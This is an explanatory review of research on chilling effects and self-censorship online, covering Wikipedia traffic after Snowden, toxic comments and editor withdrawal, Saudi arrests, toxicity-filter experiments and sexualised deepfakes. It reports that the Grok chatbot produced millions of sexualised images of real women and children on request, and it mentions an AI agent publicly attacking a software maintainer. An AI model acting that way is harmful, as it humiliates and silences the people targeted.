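Researchers can also look at the questions people skip. The political scientists Shen and Truex did this in 2021 with the World Values Survey, which covers about 100 countries. They took the share of "don't know" and missing answers to three questions about the government, democracy and human rights, and subtracted the share for three harmless questions, such as how satisfied people were with their lives. If 12% skip the sensitive questions and 4% skip the others, their index is 8 percentage points. They subtracted because people also skip questions when they have no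 opinion or don't know the answer. For example, 83 of the 641 women in the UN Women survey gave no answer about AI-assisted abuse, and uncertainty is a more likely reason than fear.

The index averaged 2.2 points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in democracies. China scored among the highest, but most authoritarian countries fell within the normal range for democracies. This could mean that few people in those countries were afraid to criticise their government. Ammar Shamaileh gives another explanation in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* (2024). Badly frightened people may praise the government instead of skipping the question, because even "don't know" sounds disloyal.

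Shamaileh's model puts answers on a scale from 1, the most critical, to 5, the most supportive, with "don't know" at 3. A person who wants to answer t but lives under a government that wants to hear 5 gives the answer closest to

(5d + ct) ÷ (d + c),

where d is the cost of displeasing the government and c is the discomfort of lying. Take a harsh critic with t = 1 and c = 0.5. If d is 0.1, the formula gives 1.7, so the critic answers 2 and tones the criticism down. If d is 0.5, it gives exactly 3, and the critic says "don't know". If d is 0.9, it gives 3.6, and the critic claims to support the government. Skipped answers therefore increase as mild fear grows and then decrease as it becomes severe, so a low score can mean either freedom or terror.

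Skipped questions would be an even less reliable guide to harassment of journalists, because trolls have no official answer that a frightened reporter could give instead. List experiments work better here, but they show only how many people have held back. Activity logs record what people wrote before and after an attack, which makes it easier to judge whether the attack made them hold back.

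## Wikipedia and Reddit: measuring withdrawal in user activity

Wikipedia publishes the number of visits to each article and a record of every edit, so researchers can measure withdrawal without asking users about it. But these data don't include people's reasons for stopping, so researchers still need a comparison with people or articles that the threat did not affect.

### Reading about terrorism after the Snowden revelations

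In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked about the agency's mass surveillance of the internet. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), a paper with the same title as the later book, examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious.

Penney chose 48 English-language articles that matched the terrorism terms on a list of keywords the US Department of Homeland Security watches for on social media. Some were about weapons, such as "Dirty bomb" and "Car bomb", while others were as innocuous as "Nigeria" and "Recruitment". In a separate survey, 415 internet users rated the topics from 1 to 5. On average, they rated their likelihood of getting into trouble for reading about a topic at 1.95, and their likelihood of avoiding it if they knew the government was watching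 at 2.62.

The articles' combined views fell from an average of 2.78 million a month before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%. That comparison would mislead if views had been falling anyway, so Penney used an interrupted time series. This design fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, and attributes the break between the lines to the event. The equation is

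Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × postslope + εₜ.

Yₜ is the total number of views in month t. "Time" counts the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014. "Intervention" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on. "Postslope" is 0 before June 2013 and then counts the months since. εₜ is the monthly variation that the lines do not explain.

| Term | Meaning | Estimate for 47 articles |
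|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Monthly views at the start | 2,289,153 |
| β₁ | Change per month before June 2013 | +41,421 |
| β₂ | Immediate change in June 2013 | −693,617 |
| β₃ | Change in the slope after June 2013 | −67,513 |

Views immediately dropped by about 24%. They then fell by about 26,000 a month (the new slope, β₁ + β₃) instead of rising by 41,000.

These estimates leave out the article on Hamas, because fighting between Israel and Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014 raised its views to many times their usual level. Including it makes the immediate drop larger, at 995,085 views, but the change in slope could then be due to chance. Leaving the article out was reasonable, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on that choice.

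The lasting effect also depends on what would have happened without Snowden. If views had kept rising at the earlier rate, by August 2014 they would have reached

2,289,153 + 41,421 × 32 ≈ 3.61 million,

which is 58% more than at the start. The fitted line for that month is at about 2 million. The gap between the two is the implied long-term loss, but nobody knows whether interest in terrorism would have gone on growing for another fifteen months.

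### The comparison articles

Something other than surveillance might have reduced traffic in June 2013, so Penney ran the same analysis on articles that people should not have worried about reading. These included articles on domestic security agencies, infrastructure such as bridges and airports, and popular subjects such as *Breaking Bad*.

| Articles | Trend before June 2013 | Immediate change in June 2013 |
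|---|---|---|
| 30 most privacy-sensitive terrorism articles | Rising | −26% |
| 25 on domestic security | No clear trend | −3% (could be chance) |
| The same group without two outliers | No clear trend | −19% |
| 34 on infrastructure | Falling | −2% (could be chance) |
| 26 most popular | No clear trend | −7% (could be chance) |
| All of English Wikipedia | Rising | −15% |

The terrorism articles lost more readers than any other group, as we would expect from a chilling effect. But traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell, which accounts for more than half of the drop. Subtracting this overall decline leaves a drop of about 11 percentage points for the most sensitive articles. This figure is rough because the total for Wikipedia includes visits from phones, while the counts for individual articles do not.

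The security articles are a less reassuring comparison because they also lost views, by 19% when the outliers (the articles on the United Nations and the FBI) are excluded. Penney calls this drop statistically insignificant, but the paper's table indicates that a drop this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. After a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the drop was smaller and could easily have been chance, while the drop for the terrorism articles remained significant.

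### The dispute over the trend

Penney later presented the analysis as an expert witness for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, in its lawsuit against the NSA. The US Justice Department paid a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review the analysis. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objected that the equation assumes a single break in June 2013 instead of using the data to locate any breaks. When he moved the break to May, the equation showed a reversal there as well.

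Salzberg also pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, and only two had it in May. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because one news event can determine an article's busiest month, and an article that peaked in 2012 could still have lost a quarter of its readers in June 2013.

The Boston Marathon bombing is a more serious problem because it took place in April 2013, the month in which total views of the 47 articles peaked. A surge of interest just before June would make the trend line before June steeper, and the return to normal would then look like a sudden loss of readers. To address this, *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (Penney, 2019) reports 48 tests that compared a break in June with breaks in March, April and May. June fitted better in 46 of them, including tests that left out "Jihad" and "Ammonium nitrate", two articles whose views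 had jumped at the time of the bombing. These tests make it less likely that the decline began in April. But they only compared one break with another, so they do not rule out a surge that lasted through May and then faded.

The comparison articles do not settle the matter. A comparison group is most useful if it followed the same trend before the event, and Salzberg noted that views of the three groups had not been rising as views of the terrorism articles had. Salzberg also found that in 2015 and later, views of the terrorism articles were often back at their earlier peak, but Penney replied that the newer counts include views from phones. Readers probably did turn away from some of these articles in the summer of 2013, but the size of the effect is uncertain and the evidence that it lasted is weak.

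This study is about reading under surveillance, so even a flawless version could not show how harassment affects people who post under their own names. Someone who looks up car bombs says nothing in public that a harasser could attack, but they might fear that a government is watching. The study therefore bears on whether observation alone changes behaviour, which is one of the four factors in Penney's theory.

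### Wikipedia editors who receive abuse

Wikipedia's volunteer editors face abuse, much of it on their user talk pages, where other editors leave them messages. In *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) collected all 57 million comments on the talk pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages, including comments that the page's owner had since deleted.

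Smirnov and colleagues scored each comment with Perspective, an automated tool used by several large newspapers. It rates text on six measures: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any measure, meaning about eight in ten people would be expected to agree with the label. Perspective may be better at detecting rudeness than intimidation. A sarcastic insult scored 0.83 for toxicity, but a long-standing editor's warning that ended "I will force you out" scored 0.72, so it would count as toxic only if it reached 0.8 on another measure.

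To measure withdrawal, the researchers counted the days on which each editor made at least one edit, in the 100 days before a toxic comment and the 100 days after. Activity often falls over time anyway, so they did the same for editors who had received a comment that was not toxic, and subtracted one change from the other:

Δ = (after − before, toxic comment) − (after − before, other comment).

They also chose the second group to match the first group's average activity over the preceding 100 days. Without this step, the groups would have differed from the start, because people who edit more attract more abuse.

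| Language | Editors in the analysis | Change in active days over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| English | 36,332 | −1.2 |
| German | 10,346 | −0.5 |
| French | 2,239 | −1.9 |
| Spanish | 2,446 | −0.6 |
| Italian | 3,567 | −0.3 |
| Russian | 1,134 | −1.2 |

The loss is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance in all six languages. Smirnov and colleagues multiply the English figure by the 80,307 editors who had received at least one toxic comment and get about 97,000 days, or 265 "human-years". An active day can consist of one small edit, so this is not equivalent to 265 years of work.

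An average loss of 1.2 active days could also arise in very different ways. If editors are normally active on 30 days in 100, everyone might edit slightly less, or 4% might quit while the rest carry on as before. Abuse may also have provoked some editors into editing more, which would be hidden in the average. In a chart of 50 editors who each received one toxic comment, some seem unaffected, some pause for a while and some never return.

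### The chance of leaving for good

On the English Wikipedia, 47% of editors leave after their first contribution, but the chance of leaving after the hundredth is only 0.7%. Smirnov and colleagues therefore compared editors who had made the same number of contributions, for every number from 1 to 100. In all six language editions they studied, editors were more likely to leave after a contribution that drew a toxic comment than after one that did not, and the chance was higher when the comment was more toxic.

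This comparison is less controlled than the one for active days because many of the contributions without a toxic comment drew no comments at all. An edit that nobody noticed differs in many ways from one that made somebody angry.

Smirnov and colleagues also simulated 1,000 new editors. With the ordinary chance of leaving, about 200 became long-term contributors, but with the chance observed after toxic comments, almost none did. The second scenario in effect assumes that every edit receives an abusive reply and that the hundredth insult is as likely to drive an editor away as the first. No group of human trolls could sustain this against a whole community, but an attacker with a language model might manage it against a few dozen editors until administrators blocked the attacker's accounts.

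### Why a dispute could explain both

Matching editors by their earlier activity does not show that the comments made them withdraw. Suppose two editors have each been active on 30 of the last 100 days. One is adding dates to biographies, while the other is in a heated argument over a politician's article and keeps having their work deleted. The second editor is more likely to be insulted and more likely to give up, and might have given up without the insult.

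A few invented numbers show how large this problem could be. Suppose that being in a dispute costs an editor three active days and that toxic comments have no effect at all. If half of the editors who receive toxic comments are in a dispute, their group loses 1.5 days on average. If a tenth of the comparison group is in a dispute, it loses 0.3. The difference is

1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 days,

the same as the estimate for English Wikipedia.

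Administrators could produce the same pattern by blocking editors. Vandals attract rude comments and then lose their accounts, and the matching does not control for this. In the log, a blocked editor looks much the same as one who quit out of fear.

Nastier comments were associated with larger losses of editor activity, which is consistent with the comments causing the losses. But angrier disputes also produce nastier comments, so the disputes themselves could explain the association. The journal version is titled *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, which is more cautious than the preprint's title, which used "reduce".

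Some of the effect is probably real. In a 2015 survey that Smirnov and colleagues cite, 20% of Wikipedians who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while. The estimate may also be too low, since some insults were deleted before the editors they targeted saw them. A stronger test would take editors insulted in similar disputes and compare those who logged in before a moderator removed the insult with those who logged in after. Even that would not establish a chilling effect, because editors may leave out of disgust rather than fear.

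### Posting the rules on Reddit

Researchers can remove the problem of hidden disputes through random assignment. They cannot ethically send abuse to random people, but they can randomise measures against it. J. Nathan Matias worked with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit discussion group that had more than 13 million subscribers, to randomise which of 2,190 discussions displayed the group's rules at the top (Matias, 2019, *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*).

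Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* gives the wording of the message, which ran for about a month in 2016. The message welcomed people to the group and said that moderators would remove jokes, memes, medical advice, and abusive or off-topic comments. It also said that 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion.

Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. The message raised that by about 8 percentage points and increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 newcomers each posted one comment without the message, moderators would keep 525 and remove 475. With the message, 1,700 newcomers would post, and moderators would keep about 1,035 comments and remove about 665. The number of acceptable comments would nearly double, but moderators would also have 40%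 more to remove.

This is much stronger causal evidence than the Wikipedia studies provide. Each discussion was equally likely to display the rules, whatever its topic or tone, so across 2,190 discussions the groups with and without the rules displayed should have been alike in every other way. Displaying the rules therefore caused the increase in participation, unless the increase arose by chance.

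The experiment is less informative about fear. Matias started from the theory that worries about harassment keep people from joining in, and that visible rules ease those worries. The review *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* similarly explains that newcomers take part because they are confident that they won't be abused, but also that they can follow the group's norms. Someone who had stayed quiet because they didn't know what was acceptable in a science forum, or someone who liked being welcomed, would respond to the same message. Testing separate messages, one promising protection and another explaining what to post, would help distinguish these motives.

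Messages of this kind do not work everywhere. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven on 4,081 people using an imitation social media feed. Some reminded people of social norms, and others asked them to calm down or think of other people. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. One likely reason for the difference is that r/science had moderators who enforced the rules in the message. The studies also measured different outcomes, since this one tracked engagement with harmful posts and the r/science study tracked whether people commented for the first time.

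### Posts that people typed and abandoned

These studies infer silence from activity that falls, or that rises when conditions improve. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013), Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer came closer to observing it directly. They followed 3.9 million Facebook users for 17 days and counted how often someone typed at least five characters of a post or comment but did not publish it within ten minutes. Facebook recorded that the person had typed something, but not the words.

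Das and Kramer found that 71% of the users did this at least once. People abandoned a third of the posts they began but only 13% of the comments, perhaps because the audience for a comment is easier to picture.

The count of abandoned posts does not show why people abandoned them. A person may delete a post because they fear an employer or a mob, but also because they decided a joke wasn't funny or were interrupted, so some abandoned text is not self-censorship. The count also misses people who were too frightened to begin typing. It would be more useful as an outcome in one of the other designs. If people under attack began to abandon twice as many posts while similar people did not, that would be good evidence that they were holding something back.

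### What each design identifies

| Study | What the researchers measured | What could have caused the change | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penney | Visits to articles | News of surveillance, or interest fading after a bombing | How many people still wanted to read the articles but were afraid to |
| Smirnov and colleagues | Days with an edit, and departures | Toxic comments, or the disputes around them | Whether editors left out of fear, anger or because of a block |
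| Matias | Newcomers' comments | The message displaying the rules | Which part of the message drew people in |
| Das and Kramer | Text typed but not published | No particular event | Why people stopped |

None of these studies tests abuse written by a language model, because all their behavioural data predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The designs would need some changes to test it. An interrupted time series requires a known starting date, which the people running a covert campaign do not announce. A matched comparison of human and AI abuse requires knowing who or what wrote each message, and researchers usually cannot find this out from the target or the platform's logs. The company whose model produced the text may know, but it cannot see whether the target then posted less, so it would have to share data with the platform.

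Automated scoring would also need to improve. An attacker can instruct a language model to write politely, and a tool built to detect rudeness might give a low score to a courteous message that mentions the route a reporter's child takes to school.

A randomised experiment is still possible if researchers vary protection instead of abuse. They could adapt the design of *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, which randomly assigned people to six Reddit communities created for the study. Two communities emphasised civility, two paid members to take part and two did neither, and members answered a survey every week. With only two communities of each kind, one quarrelsome member could distort the result, so a study of harassment would do better to randomise protection across individuals. Researchers could recruit several hundred journalists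 who are already under attack, give a random half a filter that hides abusive messages, and compare what both halves publish over the following months. If those with the filter wrote more and returned to subjects they had dropped, this would suggest that the abuse had been keeping them quiet.

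## Saudi Arabia: when punishment fails to silence others

An attack on a critic can deter that person from speaking out as much afterwards, and it is more useful to a government if it also deters people who see or hear of it. *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Pan and Siegel, 2020) found that imprisoned critics in Saudi Arabia said less afterwards, but their followers and peers did not. The lack of effect on others is surprising, because the Saudi government has imprisoned, flogged and tortured people for what they wrote online.

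### The prisoners and the comparison groups

Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel, researchers at Stanford University, searched news and human rights reports for well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned between 2010 and January 2017 over their online activity. They found 49, of whom 36 still had active Twitter accounts. The government had released 25 of the 36. The prisoners included Sunni clerics, campaigners for the Shia minority and women's rights activists such as Loujain al-Hathloul, who live-tweeted an attempt to drive into the country in 2014, when women were banned from driving there.

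Pan and Siegel compared the prisoners with three groups. The first was their followers, 8.5 million users in Saudi Arabia who had retweeted, mentioned or replied to them. The researchers counted these interactions and read a wider range of tweets from about 30,000 of the users. The second group was 14 prominent people who tweeted about similar things but had stayed out of prison. The third was the general public, whose Google searches for the prisoners' names show what people looked up in private. If people were curious but afraid, tweets should have fallen while searches did not.

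Arabic speakers rated the tweets from −1 (critical of the government) to +1 (supportive). To test whether a change in the number of tweets could be due to chance, Pan and Siegel repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random dates in place of the real ones.

| Group | Activity | Attitude to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Released critics | Fewer tweets, both in the first month and over the first year | From −0.7 in the month before arrest to +0.15 in the month after release; negative again over the year, but less so than before |
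| Followers | No detectable change in how often they engaged with the prisoners | More critical, but some of the differences could be chance |
| Similar prominent people | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| General public | Searches jumped after the arrests and soon returned to normal | – |

The released critics clearly held back. One activist who had defended the Arab Spring uprisings wrote after prison that Prince Mohammed bin Salman had "truly impressed me". If prison had changed these people's minds, they would probably not have drifted back towards criticism within a year, so fear is the more likely explanation. People tend to get arrested just after an unusually critical month, so they would have become somewhat less critical anyway, but that doesn't explain why on average they switched to praise. The effect on the prisoners may be larger than the table shows, because 13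 of the 49 had no active account in 2017 and some of them may have quit Twitter altogether.

The increase in criticism among followers is not consistently significant, so the safer conclusion is that the arrests did not reduce criticism. The paper's abstract goes further and reports "more online dissent". The released critics averaged 60 retweets per tweet in the year after release, up from 13 in the year before arrest, though some of that rise may reflect Twitter's growth in the country. The tweets being shared were also friendlier to the government than before, so the rise was not entirely bad for it.

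### Why the audience was not deterred

Pan and Siegel suggest that followers felt safe in a crowd. If the government had arrested 850 of the 8.5 million users, each user's chance of arrest would have been 1 in 10,000. Under the deterrence inequality, the average user would then stop only if prison were 10,000 times as bad as tweeting is good. Prison may well be that bad, so the arithmetic doesn't fully explain why people kept tweeting, but it does show how a large crowd lowers each person's risk. In the earlier example with 100 speakers, each departure raised the risk for those who stayed. Among millions, that spiral would hardly start, because one departure barely changes anyone else's risk.

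Prominent people similar to those imprisoned were too well known to go unnoticed in a crowd. Pan and Siegel suggest that the arrests did not deter them because they already knew they could go to prison at any time. If so, the study measures the effect of one more arrest, not of living under a government that arrests people. Many Saudis may already have been too frightened to criticise the government, and they would not appear in the data.

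The way the researchers chose people also makes deterrence harder to find. The sample of 30,000 followers includes only people who engaged with a prisoner at least once after the arrest, so it leaves out anyone the arrest scared off completely. About 19% of all the users who had engaged before an arrest (13.3 ÷ 71.5) never did so afterwards, though nobody knows how many of them would have lost interest anyway. Pan and Siegel picked the 14 prominent people by their tweets from 2013 and 2014, so they could not have included someone whom an arrest in 2011 had frightened into silence. At least two of the 14 later lived abroad, and the option of leaving may have made them bolder.

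The study is still strong evidence that publicised arrests did not cause a general retreat. The number of interactions held steady even among people who had engaged with the prisoners before the arrests, so newcomers were not just replacing people who left. The data end in January 2017, so it is uncertain whether this remained true. Later that year the government began arresting people on a much larger scale, including about 500 business people, princes, ministers and activists in one purge. Arrests on that scale could convince ordinary people that they might be next.

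### How suppression draws attention

The jump in searches for the prisoners' names is an example of the Streisand effect. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) gives another example. When France's intelligence agency reportedly asked for part of an online encyclopedia article to be removed, the article became the most-viewed page on the site.

Their own study is about a different way censorship can backfire, which they call the gateway effect. China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. People who wanted to keep using it had to get a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through another country. The VPN also let them open everything else the government had blocked.

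The researchers tracked this using posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. The average number of people posting to Instagram each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so 53% got round the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place in China's iPhone download rankings. New Twitter accounts from the mainland increased by more than 600% that day, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. The protests probably don't explain the surge, because they had begun three days earlier and Twitter use in Hong Kong did not jump.

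Most of the newcomers followed entertainers and athletes, and only 1% of their first ten tweets were about Hong Kong politics. By their second day, they discussed it about as much as established users did. Views of blocked political pages on the Chinese Wikipedia also jumped, although those counts include readers outside China.

People just wanted to keep up a habit, and Hobbs and Roberts stress that none of this required anger at the government or curiosity about forbidden material. In the terms Roberts uses elsewhere, the block was friction rather than fear, because China did not punish people for using VPNs. The Instagram case shows that clumsy suppression can widen access to what a government wants to hide, but it is not evidence about how people respond to threats.

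### Abuse that keeps spectators busy

A field experiment raises a more direct objection to the chilling model because it suggests that abuse can make people more active. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension on their computers. After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half the participants, chosen at random, for six weeks without their knowledge.

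The extension hid any text that its software predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic. The software was trained on comments rated by people whose instructions defined a toxic comment partly as one likely to drive readers out of a conversation or keep them from giving their views. If the raters correctly judged how most people react, hiding such comments should have made the participants more active.

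The extension hid about 7% of the content the sites showed. Participants spent 9% less time on Facebook and 7% less on YouTube, but their time on Twitter did not change detectably. They also saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and opened fewer comment sections on Facebook and Twitter. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, which suggests that toxicity attracts people partly by making them curious.

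Most of these measures concern reading, and the evidence on speaking is mixed. The combined number of likes, posts and reposts fell by about 10% on Facebook, which could be chance, and did not fall on Twitter. But on their phones, where the extension could not hide anything, participants sent 0.86 fewer tweets a day, compared with an average of 2.8. If that result is reliable, seeing less abuse made people post less. Their posts on Facebook and Twitter were also 25% to 30% less toxic, so some of the lost activity was probably abuse.

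A social media company could take this as a reason to leave abuse alone, but a less toxic feed need not be less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users, a feed that gave less space to toxic posts and to people who post constantly was just as enjoyable. However, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a similar six-week experiment with 664 people that hiding toxic content can have negative psychological effects.

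Harassment may still silence its targets when total activity rises, because the total doesn't show who has stopped speaking. In a hypothetical forum, 100 people each post ten times a week, making 1,000 posts. Abuse drives out five of them, and the other 95 each post once more a week to argue about it. The forum now has 95 × 11 = 1,045 posts a week, an increase of 4.5%. But it would have lost its most important contributors if those five were the only members who had worked inside the ministry under discussion.

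The experiment could not have detected such a loss. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did not separate abuse aimed at participants from abuse they only saw, and most of the abuse that most people see on social media is aimed at someone else. They also recruited mainly through adverts on Twitter, which cannot reach people who have already left it. The participants who had seen the most toxic content beforehand lost the most interest when it disappeared, as one would expect of people who had stayed despite the abuse or because of it.

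### When attacks silence and when they backfire

Few studies have varied the conditions of an attack, so explanations of why some succeed and others fail are mostly conjecture. Visibility is probably the most important condition. The Saudi arrests in the study were all public, so Pan and Siegel could not compare them with secret ones, but they expect hidden repression to cause less backlash. This is plausible, because followers can't support a reporter against private threats they don't know about, and mass reporting looks from outside like a platform enforcing its rules. But a hidden attack can't frighten anyone except its target, and the target can make it public, as a software maintainer did after an AI agent attacked them by name.

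Support for the target should make punishment more likely to backfire. Pan and Siegel partially tested this by comparing prisoners with larger and smaller followings, and found no significant difference in how their followers reacted. However, even the less popular prisoners were famous enough for the press to cover their arrests. Nobody has tested whether an exile with 200 followers would get the same loyalty. In the Finnish survey, professionals with supportive colleagues or supervisors censored themselves less, which is consistent with support helping people resist being silenced, but this is only a correlation.

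The evidence is strongest that a threat's credibility matters, at least for its targets. The Saudis released from prison had experienced what the government could do, and they criticized it less afterwards. Credibility does not seem to be enough to deter an audience, since every Saudi knew that the government could imprison people, yet the arrests did not silence others. Pan and Siegel think that observers must also learn something new about their own risk, and that jailing ordinary users would therefore deter more people than jailing celebrities. The Saudi data cannot be used to test this idea, though China did arrest ordinary users for online dissent in 2013, including a middle-school student. Abuse from anonymous accounts is a much weaker threat than prison, so the drop in criticism among released prisoners is a poor guide to what AI-written harassment would achieve. Some of the exiles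 whom Chinese operators attacked were still posting afterwards.

How easily people can leave is the least studied condition. A volunteer Wikipedia editor can find another hobby after a week of insults, but Saudi critics had few other places to speak because the government controlled the press and banned parties and demonstrations. That may be why so many stayed. The Instagram block is a loose parallel, since the users who had received the most likes and comments were the most likely to get around it. Unlike leaving a platform, leaving the country makes it easier for critics to keep speaking, because a government cannot easily arrest them in exile, though it can still harass them online.

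## Sexualised deepfakes of women in public life

A sexualised deepfake is a realistic AI-made picture or video that puts a real person in a sexual scene. Unlike a threat of prison, which deters people only if they believe that someone might carry it out, a deepfake can humiliate its target even when every viewer knows it is fake. The clearest examples come from the winter of 2025–26, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly altered photographs of women, often directly below the request.

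### What Grok produced

In December 2025, xAI let Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, edit images. Users asked the account to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and it posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, separately estimated how many were sexualised.

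| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the estimate | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children, including people in swimwear or underwear |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Both used AI to classify the images, and the newspaper's reporters checked a selection by hand. The CCDH then scaled up its sample. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 images were sexualised, and the group put Grok's total output at about 4.6 million:

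(12,995 ÷ 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million.

With a sample that large, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point, so the gap between the two estimates comes mostly from what each one counted. The CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or try to establish consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its total may therefore include images that people requested of themselves.

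The group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000, which treats the middle of that range as its minimum.

The targets included women in politics such as Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images could hardly have fooled anyone. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok put a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor and a bikini on the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis that week.

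### After the restrictions

On 8 January, X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying users. Six days later, it announced that it had stopped the account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW reports that this restriction applied to paying users too. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits did not cover Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the service.

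Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how much of the imagery Grok made on X and left publicly available was intimate imagery of real people. They collected two million of Grok's conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March and analysed the 50,041 in which it had made an image they could still retrieve. A model flagged 2,643 conversations where a user seemed to have asked for intimate imagery of a real person and received it. One researcher reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The figure is 2.94% without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured.

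The fall from 41% to 3% exaggerates the improvement, because Fontana and colleagues counted only images that users had explicitly requested as intimate, while the newspaper counted anything sexualised. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions. Still, a large fall is likely, given how many of the January requests were for bikinis. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases after the restrictions, about 34 each.

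### Humiliation without deception

A sexualised deepfake can harm its target even when nobody thinks it is real. A fact-check can correct a false belief, but people have still seen the picture. The target knows that colleagues, relatives and voters have looked at it, and that the person who requested it can request another. On X, the photographs that a woman posted could also be used to make these pictures, so each new post carried a risk.

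The deterrence inequality from the start can be extended to show this. Let h₁ be the harm of being seen in the image, h₂ the extra harm if everyone believed it (a lost job or lost votes, say), and q the share of viewers who do believe it. A person speaks if

b > p × (h₁ + q × h₂).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benefit of speaking is b = 10, the chance of attack is p = 8%, h₁ = 150 and h₂ = 100. If everyone believes the image, the expected harm is 0.08 × 250 = 20. A perfect fact-check cuts q to zero and the expected harm to 12, which still exceeds 10, so the woman stays silent. But if h₁ were only 100, the same fact-check would reduce the expected harm to 8 and she would speak.

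Labels on AI-generated images work the same way. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has required the makers of older generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). A reliable mark would lower q without changing h₁.

A target can also respond without leaving the debate. She might stop posting photographs of herself but keep arguing about housing policy, and the public loses little from that kind of self-censorship. This is harder for a candidate, since voters expect to see her.

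### Rana Ayyub and Cara Hunter

In April 2018, a pornographic video with the face of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, on another woman's body spread through WhatsApp and social media, and strangers circulated her phone number. Ayyub had spoken to international broadcasters about the rape and murder of an eight-year-old girl in Jammu and Kashmir, and about the Hindu nationalist politicians who rallied behind the accused.

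Ayyub described the effects in an essay for HuffPost UK later that year. She could tell at once that the video was fake, because the woman in it was much younger and had straight hair. She still ended up in hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations. She wrote that she had been outspoken online, but now censored herself and was more careful about what she posted. Her essay is direct testimony of a partial chilling effect, since she went on reporting and later became a columnist for the Washington Post.

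In April 2022, a few weeks before Cara Hunter defended her seat in the Northern Ireland Assembly, a pornographic video falsely said to show her spread on WhatsApp. Hunter has said that a man propositioned her in the street because of it, and that she held off denying it publicly during the campaign because a denial would have sent more people looking for the video. She won by 14 votes and has since campaigned for laws against such material.

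Whether people believed the video mattered more in Hunter's case. The man in the street had apparently taken it as real, and she won by only 14 votes, so a handful of voters who thought the same could have cost her the seat. That would have been persuasion through a lie about a candidate. Hunter's silence about the video was a different kind of loss, and it left the lie unanswered while people decided how to vote.

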